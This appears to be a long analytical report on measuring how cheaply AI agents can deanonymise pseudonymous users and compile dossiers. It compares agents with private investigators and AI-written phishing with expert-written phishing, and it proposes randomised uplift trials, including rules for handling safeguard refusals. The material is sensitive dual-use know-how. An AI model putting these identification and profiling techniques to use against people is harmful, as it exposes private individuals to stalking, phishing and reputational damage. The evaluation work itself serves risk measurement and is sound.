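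The cost per correct identification also depends on how many targets have a public page to find. The Hacker News agent cost $1.50 to $6 per success in a test where every target had one. If only one target in ten had such a page, and the agent still found 67% of those, each success would cost about $15 to $60, because the attacker would also pay to search for the other nine. The agent's precision would fall too, but by an unknown amount, because the test included no one without a public page and so could not measure FPIR.

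An attacker can respond by raising the threshold, which lowers all three rates. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their system without the final ranking could still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision, even if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match. Their test is too small to support this. Among a million such accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine, so at 90% precision it could give only one wrong name. The test had only 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single wrong name among them would imply 200 per million. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the system named nobody in that group. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 per million, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right. Lermen and colleagues do warn that the measure varies a lot when matches are rare.

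Evaluators can avoid this problem by stating the lowest π, the share of targets that have a match, at which their test supports the precision they claim. For example, if a method has 50% recall and makes no errors on 5,000 unmatchable accounts, the test supports a claim of 90% precision only when π is at least about 1%.

### Whether obscurity "no longer holds"

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users "no longer holds". The evidence supports this well as a claim about what it costs to try to identify someone. Running the agent on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, while the hypothetical investigator, taking six hours per account, would charge $3 million.

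The chance of success is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, the stripped profiles were easier to identify than most. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' online summary raised a similar objection to the matching experiments. Another reader thought the Anthropic interviews were the closest thing to a proper test, because the company had redacted them before release.

Identification rates were much lower for interviews. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 7% of the 125 scientists, though it tried only 33 of them, and Wen and Li identified 3.4% of all 1,250 interviewees. These rates may be below 67% partly because an interviewee gave one conversation, while a Hacker News user could have years of comments. Neither study separates the effect of caution from the effect of having less text.

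Ko and colleagues provide a partial replication with people who never linked their names to their records. In 2006 AOL released users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had plainly identified themselves, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, an agent with web access produced a name that the researchers could corroborate. This supports the claim that agents can identify people from scattered clues on the open web. It doesn't give a success rate for ordinary users, because the researchers picked the 40 from about 1.6 million histories for being rich in clues. It doesn't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many of the 40 were identifiable.

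The claim is therefore convincing for people who write a lot and have a detailed page under their own name. For more careful people, if each attempt cost $1 to $4 and 5% succeeded, a correct name would cost $20 to $80 before checking, still much less than six hours of an investigator's time. Most of them would remain unnamed after one attempt, because they had left too few clues or the agent had missed them. A better agent or one careless post could change that.

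### What newer models have changed

The strongest models in Lermen and colleagues' matching experiments date from late 2025. Since then, models have become able to recognise some writers without searching. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft in April 2026, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Opus 4.7 also recognised her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same answer for the first passage on a friend's computer and through the API, so the model probably did not get her name from her account.

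Piper has published a great deal, but models may also recognise people who aren't famous. The blogger behind *Claude knows who you are*, who claims to be one of the most minor internet personalities, repeated the experiment and was also recognised. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) tested this more systematically. The models it tested identified many human authors from a single text, without tools, web access or a list of candidates.

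Lermen and colleagues' system mostly used what people said about their lives. A writer who mentions no town, job or family could defeat it, but might still have a recognisable style. For people with a lot of published writing, the cost of a first guess has dropped from a few dollars for a web investigation to the price of one short query.

These demonstrations provide much less information about precision. Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and the model failed to name them. For one friend's messages in a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. It attributed a different friend's writing to yet another friend. Piper suspects that people pick up habits of style from their social circle. Her test encouraged guessing because she had asked for an author's name. It shows how a model can behave when the real author is someone whose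 writing it was not trained on. In the formula's terms, the model had a high TPR for well-known writers and a high FPIR for everyone else.

Readers of The Argument pointed out two ways such a test can go wrong. One found that Claude kept guessing writers he had listed in his account preferences, and repeatedly named Piper once he had deleted the list. Another wondered whether the model favoured Piper because she was known for playing this guessing game with AI models. To check this, an evaluator can use a blank account, include passages by writers with a style similar to hers, and count how often the model names Piper for text she didn't write.

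The models' explanations can't replace such a count. Piper says the reasons they gave were often nonsense, even when they named her correctly. An attacker who asks a model why it thinks a particular nurse is quietharbour may get a persuasive answer whether or not the model is right.

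## Comparing the agent with professional investigators

The comparisons so far have used a hypothetical investigator who spends six hours on an account and charges $50 an hour. To get a real figure, an evaluator has to hire investigators, give them and the agent the same task, and record what each spends. Paleka and colleagues did this in a study published on 1 December 2026. Their investigators started with a name and looked for facts about the person's life, so the result applies to compiling dossiers, not to identifying the person behind an account like quietharbour's.

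### Seven volunteers and 88 questions

The agent needs a person's name and enough detail to rule out namesakes. According to Antipov, it then works almost without supervision, searching social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old data leaks. The researchers gave it no access to closed government or company systems.

The researchers hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to compete with the agent. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering their families, relationships, homes and other parts of their lives. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) ("AI can already doxx everyone"), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the researchers had set the questions in advance. This matters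 because questions based on what the agent had already found would have guaranteed it a good score.

The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer, at an average cost of $284, and got 55% of the answers right. The agent reached the same score for $16. With a budget of $70 per volunteer, it got 78% right. It also correctly answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

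There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer, which gives these costs:

| | Investigators | Agent, smaller budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per volunteer | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Share of answers right | 55% | 55% | 78% |
| Right answers per volunteer | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Cost per right answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7.10 |

### Why "18 times cheaper" applies to one score

Dividing $284 by $16 gives just under 18, the ratio in the paper's abstract, which compares the investigators' cost with the agent's at a score of 55%. At the larger budget, the agent's right answers cost $7.10 each on average, and its cost advantage over the investigators falls to a little under sixfold. The extra $54 bought about 2.9 more right answers per volunteer, at about $19 each. That is eight times the average cost of its earlier right answers, presumably because the agent had already answered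 the easy questions.

The cost ratio at 78% is unknown because the investigators never reached that score. If they had continued to find answers at the same rate, they would have reached it for about $403, making the agent almost six times cheaper. But they would probably have slowed down, as the agent did, which would make the ratio larger. If they couldn't have reached 78% online at all, there would be no ratio to calculate.

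The 18-fold cost difference is also sensitive to small changes in the investigators' score. Treating the 88 questions as independent gives that score a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 65%. If the investigators' true score were 65%, the agent would have needed about $39 to match them, judging by a straight line between its two results, and would have been only seven times cheaper. If it were 45%, the agent would have matched them for less than $16. The real uncertainty is wider because the questions aren't fully independent. There were only seven volunteers, and someone with a common name and no social media is hard to research on every question.

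The comparison also leaves out some costs. The $284 is almost exactly four hours' pay, so it probably excludes any database subscriptions that the investigators' hourly rate doesn't cover. Investigators check their answers before handing them over, but somebody who runs an agent has to do the checking themselves. An hour of checking at $20 would raise the agent's cost from $16 to $36, which is about an eighth of the investigators' cost.

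The attacker also needs an agent, and Paleka and colleagues did not release theirs, as 爱范儿 notes. If building one takes 40 hours at $20 an hour, as in the earlier example of a home-made tool, investigating a single target would cost $816, and hiring the investigator for $284 would be cheaper. With a hundred targets, the cost would fall to $24 each, about a twelfth of the investigator's price. The agent would therefore save money mainly for people who want to investigate many others, unless an off-the-shelf agent performs nearly as well as the one in the study.

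### The dossiers and the 30-hour estimate

The agent's open-ended dossiers on about 140 volunteers cost about $100 each. The 89 people who rated their dossier gave it an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover, and the median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. About a quarter (27%) rated the harm the information could do as high. Among respondents, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help.

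Some dossiers also linked volunteers to anonymous accounts, including one that a volunteer had used for years. The agent can therefore sometimes find an anonymous account from a name. To calculate a success rate, an evaluator would have to ask every volunteer beforehand whether they had an anonymous account.

About 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could produce such a dossier at all. At the investigators' rate, the median estimate of 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times the price of the dossier. This is close to the ratio of 18 from the timed comparison, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the volunteers weren't investigators. Somebody who has never used a people-search service may think a home address is very hard to find, even though such a service returns it in a minute.

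The investigators' results provide a rough check on the estimate. The investigators took about 34 minutes per correct answer, so they would have produced about 53 answers in 30 hours. A 12,800-word dossier must contain more than 53 facts, though many would be easier to find than the answers to the set questions. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

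The timed comparison deserves more weight in estimating the cost ratio, because the investigators did the work and the researchers recorded what it cost. The dossier study is better evidence of how often an agent finds something a person thought was private, because it covers 89 people instead of seven.

### What the errors cost

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier, but this is compatible with high precision. The researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail and found that about 3% of the claims were false. They could not settle another 2%, so the precision was between 95% and 97%. If 3% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, a dossier with about 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing an error, and a dossier of 12,800 words probably contains several hundred claims.

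A typical dossier, with 300 claims, would contain nine false ones. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed in the study could have caused serious harm, which would be about one per dossier. In one case, the agent wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, and the participant said such a claim could destroy someone's career. In another, a family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent took the cat to be the volunteer's sister. Anyone who opened the page would see that mistake. The accusation is more dangerous because it looks like a conclusion from evidence, and a reader who checks a few other statements will find them true. The agent showed some skepticism, as it noticed when the researchers planted false details about one volunteer.

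Checking all 300 claims at two minutes each would take ten hours and cost $720 at the investigators' rate. This would raise the total cost from $100 to $820 and reduce the apparent saving from 22-fold to less than threefold. Few attackers would check everything, though. A stalker may need only the address to be right, and can confirm it by going there. An employer who buys a dossier on a job applicant may check nothing, and the applicant may never learn why they were turned down.

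The dossiers' precision (at least 95%) can be higher than the agent's score on the set questions (78%) because the agent chooses what to include in a dossier and can leave out whatever it failed to find. A dossier could be 97% accurate and still lack the address an attacker wanted. The set questions test whether the agent can find particular facts, so they are the better measure of its usefulness to an attacker who wants something specific. The dossiers show what it finds when nobody knows what to ask, such as the affair that one volunteer thought was well hidden.

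### Whether the comparison was fair

Antipov reports that the researchers acknowledge the investigators worked under worse conditions than usual, because they couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use records that aren't online. A phone call to a former neighbour might have settled a question that they couldn't settle in four hours of searching. For a client choosing between an agent and an investigator, the comparison is therefore too favourable to the agent. The restriction matters less for mass doxxing, because nobody would pay investigators to interview the neighbours of 2,800 Hong Kong protesters.

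Letting the investigators use AI probably made the measured saving smaller. The 18-fold figure compares the agent with professionals who could already ask a chatbot for help, and who might have scored lower or taken longer without it. AI's total effect on the cost of an investigation could therefore be larger than 18-fold. How much larger depends on what the investigators used AI for, and measuring it would take another group of investigators who work without AI.

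Three investigators are also too few to represent a profession. If one had scored 75% and the other two 45%, the average would still be 55%, but a client who knew this would hire the best one. On the straight line used above, matching that investigator would cost the agent about $63, which is between four and five times cheaper than hiring the investigator. The comparison could also understate the agent's advantage, because skilled investigators may charge far more than $72 an hour.

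The agent had another advantage because the researchers measured it at two budgets and the investigators at only one. The investigators' four hours is at the short end for a professional, and much of that time may go on routine searches that produce little by themselves. An investigator who had found a volunteer's relatives by the fourth hour might have answered several more questions given a fifth.

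The agent and the investigators both received the volunteers' names, which favoured neither but limits what the result covers. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues wrote that their agent's identifications of forum users matched what would take a dedicated investigator hours. The December comparison can't confirm this, because its investigators never had to work out who someone was. Investigators might do relatively better at that task, for instance by recognising a local nickname in quietharbour's posts, or much worse, because they would first have to read four years of those posts.

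### Reading posts and writing phishing emails

Two other studies compare AI with people on narrower tasks. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoProfiler, a system that reads the posts of a pseudonymous account and lists what they reveal about the writer, such as occupation, health and relationships. The paper reports that AutoProfiler is over 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers.

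AutoProfiler divides the work among four agents, a design inspired by how police profile unknown offenders. One plans, one collects the posts, and one notes personal details and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The fourth merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. They work through the account ten posts at a time until none remain.

Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 1,000 inferred details and counted a detail as correct only if both agreed. They judged every detail with a confidence score above 3 to be correct. But the users were pseudonymous, so the judges could assess only whether the posts supported a conclusion. If quietharbour had lied about her age, AutoProfiler would have inferred the wrong age and both judges would have marked it correct. The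 researchers also tested 220 Twitter accounts belonging to verified figures and people with public profiles, whose details they could check against public information.

The speed ratio is plausible because most of this work is reading. At 42 words each, 857 posts contain about 36,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need two and a half hours to read them, and a system 120 times faster would need 75 seconds.

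But reading is only part of an investigation. In the ten-hour example used earlier, collecting traces took four hours. Making that step 120 times faster would reduce it to two minutes, but the other six hours would remain, so the whole investigation would be only 1.7 times faster. AutoProfiler doesn't search the web or name the writer. Du and colleagues left out a deanonymisation step because it raised ethical concerns and would be difficult to evaluate. AutoProfiler's ratio is higher than that of Paleka and colleagues' agent (50 against 18) because its task is easier, so the ratios don't show that it is the more powerful tool.

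The other study measured what people did when they received an attacker's email. Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving away information, and they work better when they mention something personal. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, built a tool that collects people's digital footprints and uses them to write such emails. They tested four kinds of email on 101 participants:

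| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group of ordinary scam emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with help from a person | 56% |

Clicks can be counted without anyone having to judge whether a profile was accurate. The personalised emails got so many more clicks than the ordinary ones that chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that AI equals the experts is weaker. If each kind of email went to about 25 people, the AI's true click rate could be as much as 28 percentage points higher or lower than the experts'.

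Clicks also depend on how well the email is written, so they don't measure the quality of the research alone. A well-written email might succeed with one correct detail and two wrong ones, and accurate research might not lead to a click because the email was clumsy. To test the research, an evaluator could have the experts write emails from the AI's notes, and the AI write emails from the experts' notes. If emails based on the AI's notes got as many clicks as those based on the experts' notes, regardless of who wrote them, the AI's research would be about as useful for phishing.

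### Designing a better comparison

An improved version of Paleka and colleagues' test would record the investigators' answers after one, two, four and eight hours, and the agent's answers at several budgets. The evaluator could then plot score against cost for each and report the cost ratio at every score both reached. If the agent were 18 times cheaper at a score of 55% and five times cheaper at 75%, readers could use the figure that fits the attacker they are worried about.

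As with naming accounts, the scoring should count wrong answers separately from blanks. Some questions should have no true answer, such as the name of a sister when the person has none. Markers shouldn't know which answers came from the agent, and the volunteers should supply the true answers before any searching starts.

The evaluator should also test separate cases that start from a pseudonymous account instead of a name, including some accounts whose owners have no public page. Investigators may do well on accounts like these if experience has taught them when to stop, while an agent may offer the nearest match. Without these cases, the evaluator will still have to guess how long an investigator takes in order to estimate the cost of deanonymising somebody.

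The evaluator should count the same costs for the agent and the investigators, including subscriptions and the time needed to check an answer to an agreed standard. If investigators may also make calls or visit record offices, the evaluator should report the cost and results of that work separately. Readers could then see which facts an agent can't yet find, however much is spent.

A larger test is affordable. Paleka and colleagues' investigators would have cost about $2,000 if one person worked on each volunteer, and about $6,000 if all three worked on every volunteer. Hiring two investigators for each of 40 volunteers, for eight hours each at $72 an hour, would cost about $46,000. Running the agent on the same people at $70 each would add $2,800. With 12 questions per volunteer, the margin of error on the investigators' score would fall from about ten percentage points to between four and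 five, before accounting for some people being harder to research than others.

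## Running a trial with novices and experts

An agent that matches professional investigators when it works alone may still be of little use to quietharbour's resentful ex-colleague. The ex-colleague has to phrase the request, notice when the agent is investigating the wrong nurse, and decide whether to believe the name it returns. They might also have found her without AI. To measure how much the agent helps people like this, an evaluator needs a trial in which some of them have the agent and others don't.

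### Why an agent's own score isn't enough

Lermen and colleagues stripped the Hacker News profiles to create a task meant to be difficult for a motivated human. The agent's 67% recall doesn't show how many of the same users a person with a search engine could have identified in an evening.

Adding a person can also raise or lower the score. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models and the internet, and others only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with the models, or roughly three and a half times higher. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, although the paper describes it as how many times more accurate the novices became.

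The models often did better without the novices. On one set of laboratory questions, novices with models scored 42% and models alone scored 61%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Testing only the models would have overestimated the assisted novices on the first set and underestimated them on the second.

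Much of this evidence comes from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without the models. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who usually did one programming task each. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an agent may be better at investigating anyway. If the more technical half of a class picks the agent and finds twice as many people, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agent. Random assignment evens out skill and motivation between the groups, apart from chance differences.

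As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned novices and trained investigators to deanonymise people with or without AI. Li argues that off-the-shelf agents lower the technical barrier, since a few plain-language requests were enough to match interviews to publications, but Li is a researcher who knew what to ask for. Paleka and colleagues compared their agent with professionals who could already use AI, and did not test novices.

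The closest design comes from *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), which had people and an agent do the harmless task of finding named scholars' profile pages. In one arm (a group working under the same conditions), a person searched without AI. In another, a person used a chat assistant with web search and checked each suggestion. The agent worked alone. The two human arms covered different sets of only five scholars each, so any difference between their results could come from the scholars rather than the tools. The researchers also scored everyone against the pages that at least one search had found, so the scores don't account for pages that every search missed.

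### What happened in trials on hacking and laboratory work

The trial most like a deanonymisation trial tested hacking, which attackers of varying skill also do at a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

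The difference between novices' 18-point gain and experts' five-point gain suggests that novices gain more, but the trial was too small to establish this. If the 157 people had been split into four equal groups with success rates of around 30%, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would be nearly 30 points in either direction.

Among participants who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These ratios were also not significant, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enables slower novices who would otherwise have given up to finish, their long times reduce the measured speedup. A deanonymisation trial should instead divide all the hours spent in an arm by the number of correct names, as in the cost per correct identification.

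The result was also soon out of date. Four weeks after it appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although the requests contained no real knowledge of hacking. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had failed the harder challenges after eight hours. A trial of chat assistants therefore can't replace a trial of agents, and evaluators should keep their targets so that they can test new agents on them cheaply.

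The follow-up included no novices, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. They infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. This inference is reasonable for hacking challenges, where the attacker knows at once whether the attack has worked. It is much weaker for deanonymisation, because a user whose agent names a nurse does not get that confirmation.

Even a carefully planned trial can end without a clear answer, as one laboratory study did. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

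The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot, but they underestimated the difficulty of the tasks. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have required about 75 people per arm. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A separate analysis of all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

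An earlier pilot with ten people had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that three of five novices without AI completed a bacterial experiment within two attempts, compared with four of five who had it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a task most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. But Hong and colleagues' result shows the risk of making tasks too hard. To detect uplift in deanonymisation, an evaluator should pilot the targets and choose a set in which novices can identify about 20% without AI.

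Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting a task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. After recording a participant's final answer, the evaluator could ask them to choose from a shortlist that includes the right person. This would distinguish participants who never found quietharbour's real name from those who found it and rejected it.

### Participants, tools and targets

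A deanonymisation trial needs both novices and trained investigators as participants, and three sets of tools. The evaluator randomly assigns one set to each participant, separately for novices and investigators, which makes six groups.

| Tools | What participants may use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Search engines with AI summaries blocked, face search and people-search brokers | The baseline |
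| Chat assistant | The same, plus a chatbot that can search the web | What a familiar kind of AI adds |
| Agent | The same, plus an agent that investigates by itself | The total effect of AI against ordinary search, and the effect of autonomy against the chat assistant |

The evaluator should also run the agent on every target without a participant. This costs only the model fees and shows whether participants make the agent's answers better or worse.

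Novices should have no training in investigation but may use chatbots in daily life. The investigators should have done such work for pay, for example as private investigators, researchers or journalists. Neither group will include real attackers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run trials like these, describes this as a basic limit of research on misuse. A student on an hourly wage has no grudge and may give up sooner than the ex-colleague would, and also lacks the ex-colleague's knowledge of the ward. To test how much that knowledge matters, the evaluator could give a random half of the novices a page of facts that a colleague would know.

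The targets should be consenting volunteers who have pseudonymous accounts. Some targets should have no page under their own name that anyone could match to the account. The evaluator should ensure that no participant knows a target and forbid participants from contacting anyone they find. To protect strangers who are wrongly identified as targets, participants should work on study computers and submit names only to the evaluator.

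Everyone gets the same time, for example four hours per target, and enters a best guess every half hour. A shorter limit could hide some of the benefit of AI. Scale Labs, which ran Zhang and colleagues' study with academic partners, reports that the advantage from AI often grew as people spent longer on a task. The half-hourly guesses would show whether an agent finds the right name in the first hour and the participant later rejects it.

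For each attempt, the evaluator records:

- whether the participant gave the right name, a wrong name or none
- how confident the participant was
- the hours of the participant's own attention, and separately the total time elapsed
- the money spent on lookup services and models

Attention and elapsed time need separate entries because an agent may work for forty minutes while its user has lunch.

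The payment rule affects how often participants guess. If a correct name earns $50 and a wrong one costs nothing, they should always answer. If a wrong name instead takes $50 from a bonus they were promised, they should answer only when they think they are more likely right than wrong. An investigator who wants to be at least 90% sure behaves as if a wrong name cost nine times what a right one earns. The evaluator can apply the $50 penalty to everyone and use the confidence ratings to estimate the results under a stricter standard.

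### Practice, refusals and cheating

A novice who types "who is this?" and accepts the first reply may get nothing from a tool that would have found the answer if asked a better question. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used such AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training in using language models before assigning them to arms. Even so, some participants with access to the models hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although much of the work required visual judgement. Those who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could test this. Participants should therefore practise the actual task. After assignment, each could spend four hours identifying fictional people with the tools assigned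 to their group, and the ordinary-search group should get the same amount of practice. The evaluator should also record how much each person already uses chatbots and balance the groups on it.

To measure how much weak prompting matters, the evaluator could randomly choose some extra novices in the agent group to skip the practice. If practised novices gain 25 points and unpractised ones gain five, the tool is strong but most people don't yet know how to use it. The five-point gain describes an inexperienced attacker's first attempt this month, and the 25-point gain is a better guide to what such attackers could do next year.

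The evaluator needs to set a rule for refusals before the trial starts. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But 89.6% of the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The two studies used different models and subjects, so we can't use either to predict how often a model would refuse to identify a forum user. A workable rule is to let participants rephrase a refused request or carry on with the other permitted tools while the clock runs, and to count the result under their assigned group. The evaluator also logs each refusal and the minutes lost.

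Under this rule, the trial measures the product as attackers would encounter it. To learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, the evaluator needs a version without them, like the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. If one group used both versions, its results would not show how either one performs.

Models can also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started to refuse far more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The best solution is to use a fixed version of the model. If the developer won't provide one, all the groups should work during the same weeks, so that a change in a search engine or a broker's database affects every group equally.

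Cheating is easier than in a drug trial because someone in the ordinary-search group can open a chatbot on their phone, while patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on study computers and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the group without models admitted to some use in exit surveys. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. A bonus for correct names gives people more reason to cheat, so a deanonymisation trial should take place in supervised rooms. Some of the experts suggest asking participants afterwards whether they broke the rules, and promising not to penalise those who admit it.

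### How many people the trial needs

Suppose novices name 20% of targets with ordinary search, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 40% with an agent. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. With rates of 20% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.5, so each group needs about 80 people with one target each.

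Finding out whether novices gain more than experts takes far more people than finding out whether the agent helps overall. Each group's success rate has a sampling variance of about v/n, where n is the number of people in the group, p is their success rate and v is p(1 − p). With 160 people in two groups of 80, one with the agent and one without, the variance of the difference is 2v/80, or v/40. To compare the gains of novices and experts, the evaluator has to divide the 160 people into four groups of 40 (novices and experts, with and without the agent). This comparison combines four success rates, so its variance is 4v/40, or v/10. That is four times as large, so the trial needs four times as many people to reach the original variance.

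If the difference between the gains is half as large as the main effect, the margin of error must also be half as large. That multiplies the required number of people by four again, to sixteen times the original number.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Total for two tools |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises success from 20% to 40% | 80 | 160 |
| AI raises success from 5% to 10% | 430 | 860 |
| Novices gain 20 points more than experts | 160 | 640 |
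| Novices gain 10 points more than experts | 640 | 2,560 |

The second row shows why Hong and colleagues' low completion rates were so damaging. A doubling of the success rate is much harder to detect when success is rare than when it is fairly common.

Adding the chat assistant to the third row brings the total to 960 people, including 480 trained investigators. If each person worked eight hours, including practice, at $20 an hour for novices and $72 an hour for investigators, pay alone would come to about $353,000. Recruiting that many investigators may be harder than covering their pay. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, the median sample was 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000.

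Giving each participant several targets reduces the number of recruits needed. Four attempts by one person provide less information than four attempts by different people, because someone who succeeds once is more likely to succeed again. If the correlation between a person's attempts is ρ, then m attempts are worth m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four targets and a correlation of 0.2, each person provides the equivalent of 2.5 independent attempts, so 32 people can replace a group of 80. The total work rises from 320 hours to 512, which is reasonable for investigators because they are scarce. The evaluator also needs many different targets, spread evenly over the groups, so that one unusually careless forum user doesn't determine the result.

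A realistic first trial could split 240 novices and 60 investigators evenly among three sets of tools, with 80 novices and 20 investigators using each set. It would have a good chance of detecting a 20-point gain in the novices' success rate. Among investigators, it could reliably detect only a change of more than 40 points, because each group would be so small. Investigators may already be too good to gain that much, so they need a different test.

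### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

AI agents might help novices most and close the gap between them and experts, because a novice who has never heard of a race-results page gets the same search from an agent as an investigator does. Or agents might widen the gap, because an investigator knows which questions to ask, notices when a name is wrong and can supervise many searches at once. The outcome an evaluator chooses to measure can favour either conclusion.

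Measuring success on a single target tends to show AI helping novices more than experts, because an expert who usually succeeds has little room to improve. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four. A novice who starts at a 20% success rate rises to 50%, a gain of 30 points. An expert who starts at 80% rises to 94%, a gain of 14 points, even though both people's odds improved by the same factor.

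Counting cases solved per week supports the view that AI multiplies existing skill. In the earlier examples of uplift, AI increased only the investigator's speed and only the novice's success rate. Over a 40-hour week, the investigator goes from about three correct names to 32, a gain of 29, while the novice goes from an average of 0.2 to 1.6, a gain of 1.4.

Results from a large hacking competition show signs of both levelling and multiplying. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports figures from the organiser, Hack The Box, on 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. Across all active teams, those with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as those without, but the ratio was only 1.7 in the top 5%, which looks like levelling. Other figures look like multiplying. The best teams produced up to 4.1 times as much with AI, while low-ranked teams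 with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The agents were not assigned at random, and AI may itself have lifted some teams into the top 5%, so these figures can't settle which pattern holds.

Zhang and colleagues' study also can't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because it had no group of experts with AI. Its assisted novices beat biology experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. This shows that AI can bring a novice up to the level of an expert working without AI and under time pressure.

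The trial could tell the two hypotheses apart by adding a second day. Twenty people from each of the six groups would get a queue of 20 accounts and eight hours, and could handle the accounts in any order or several at a time. The hypotheses predict different results:

| Outcome | AI levels skill | AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one target | Novices with the agent come close to investigators | A clear gap remains |
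| Share of names that are right | Similar for both | Novices accept more wrong names |
| Correct names from the queue | Similar for both | Investigators pull far ahead |
| Agent alone compared with agent and investigator | Little difference | The investigator adds a lot |

Small groups are more informative here because each person works on many accounts. If 20 investigators average two correct names each with ordinary search and four with the agent, the totals are 40 and 80. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large unless investigators differ greatly. Wages for the whole trial, including the second day, would be about $117,000.

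The queue creates a consent problem. If 120 people each work through 20 accounts drawn from 60 volunteers, up to 40 strangers would investigate each volunteer. Invented people on a closed copy of the web are a better choice for this part. They make the task less realistic, but every group faces the same artificial conditions, so comparing the groups is still useful.

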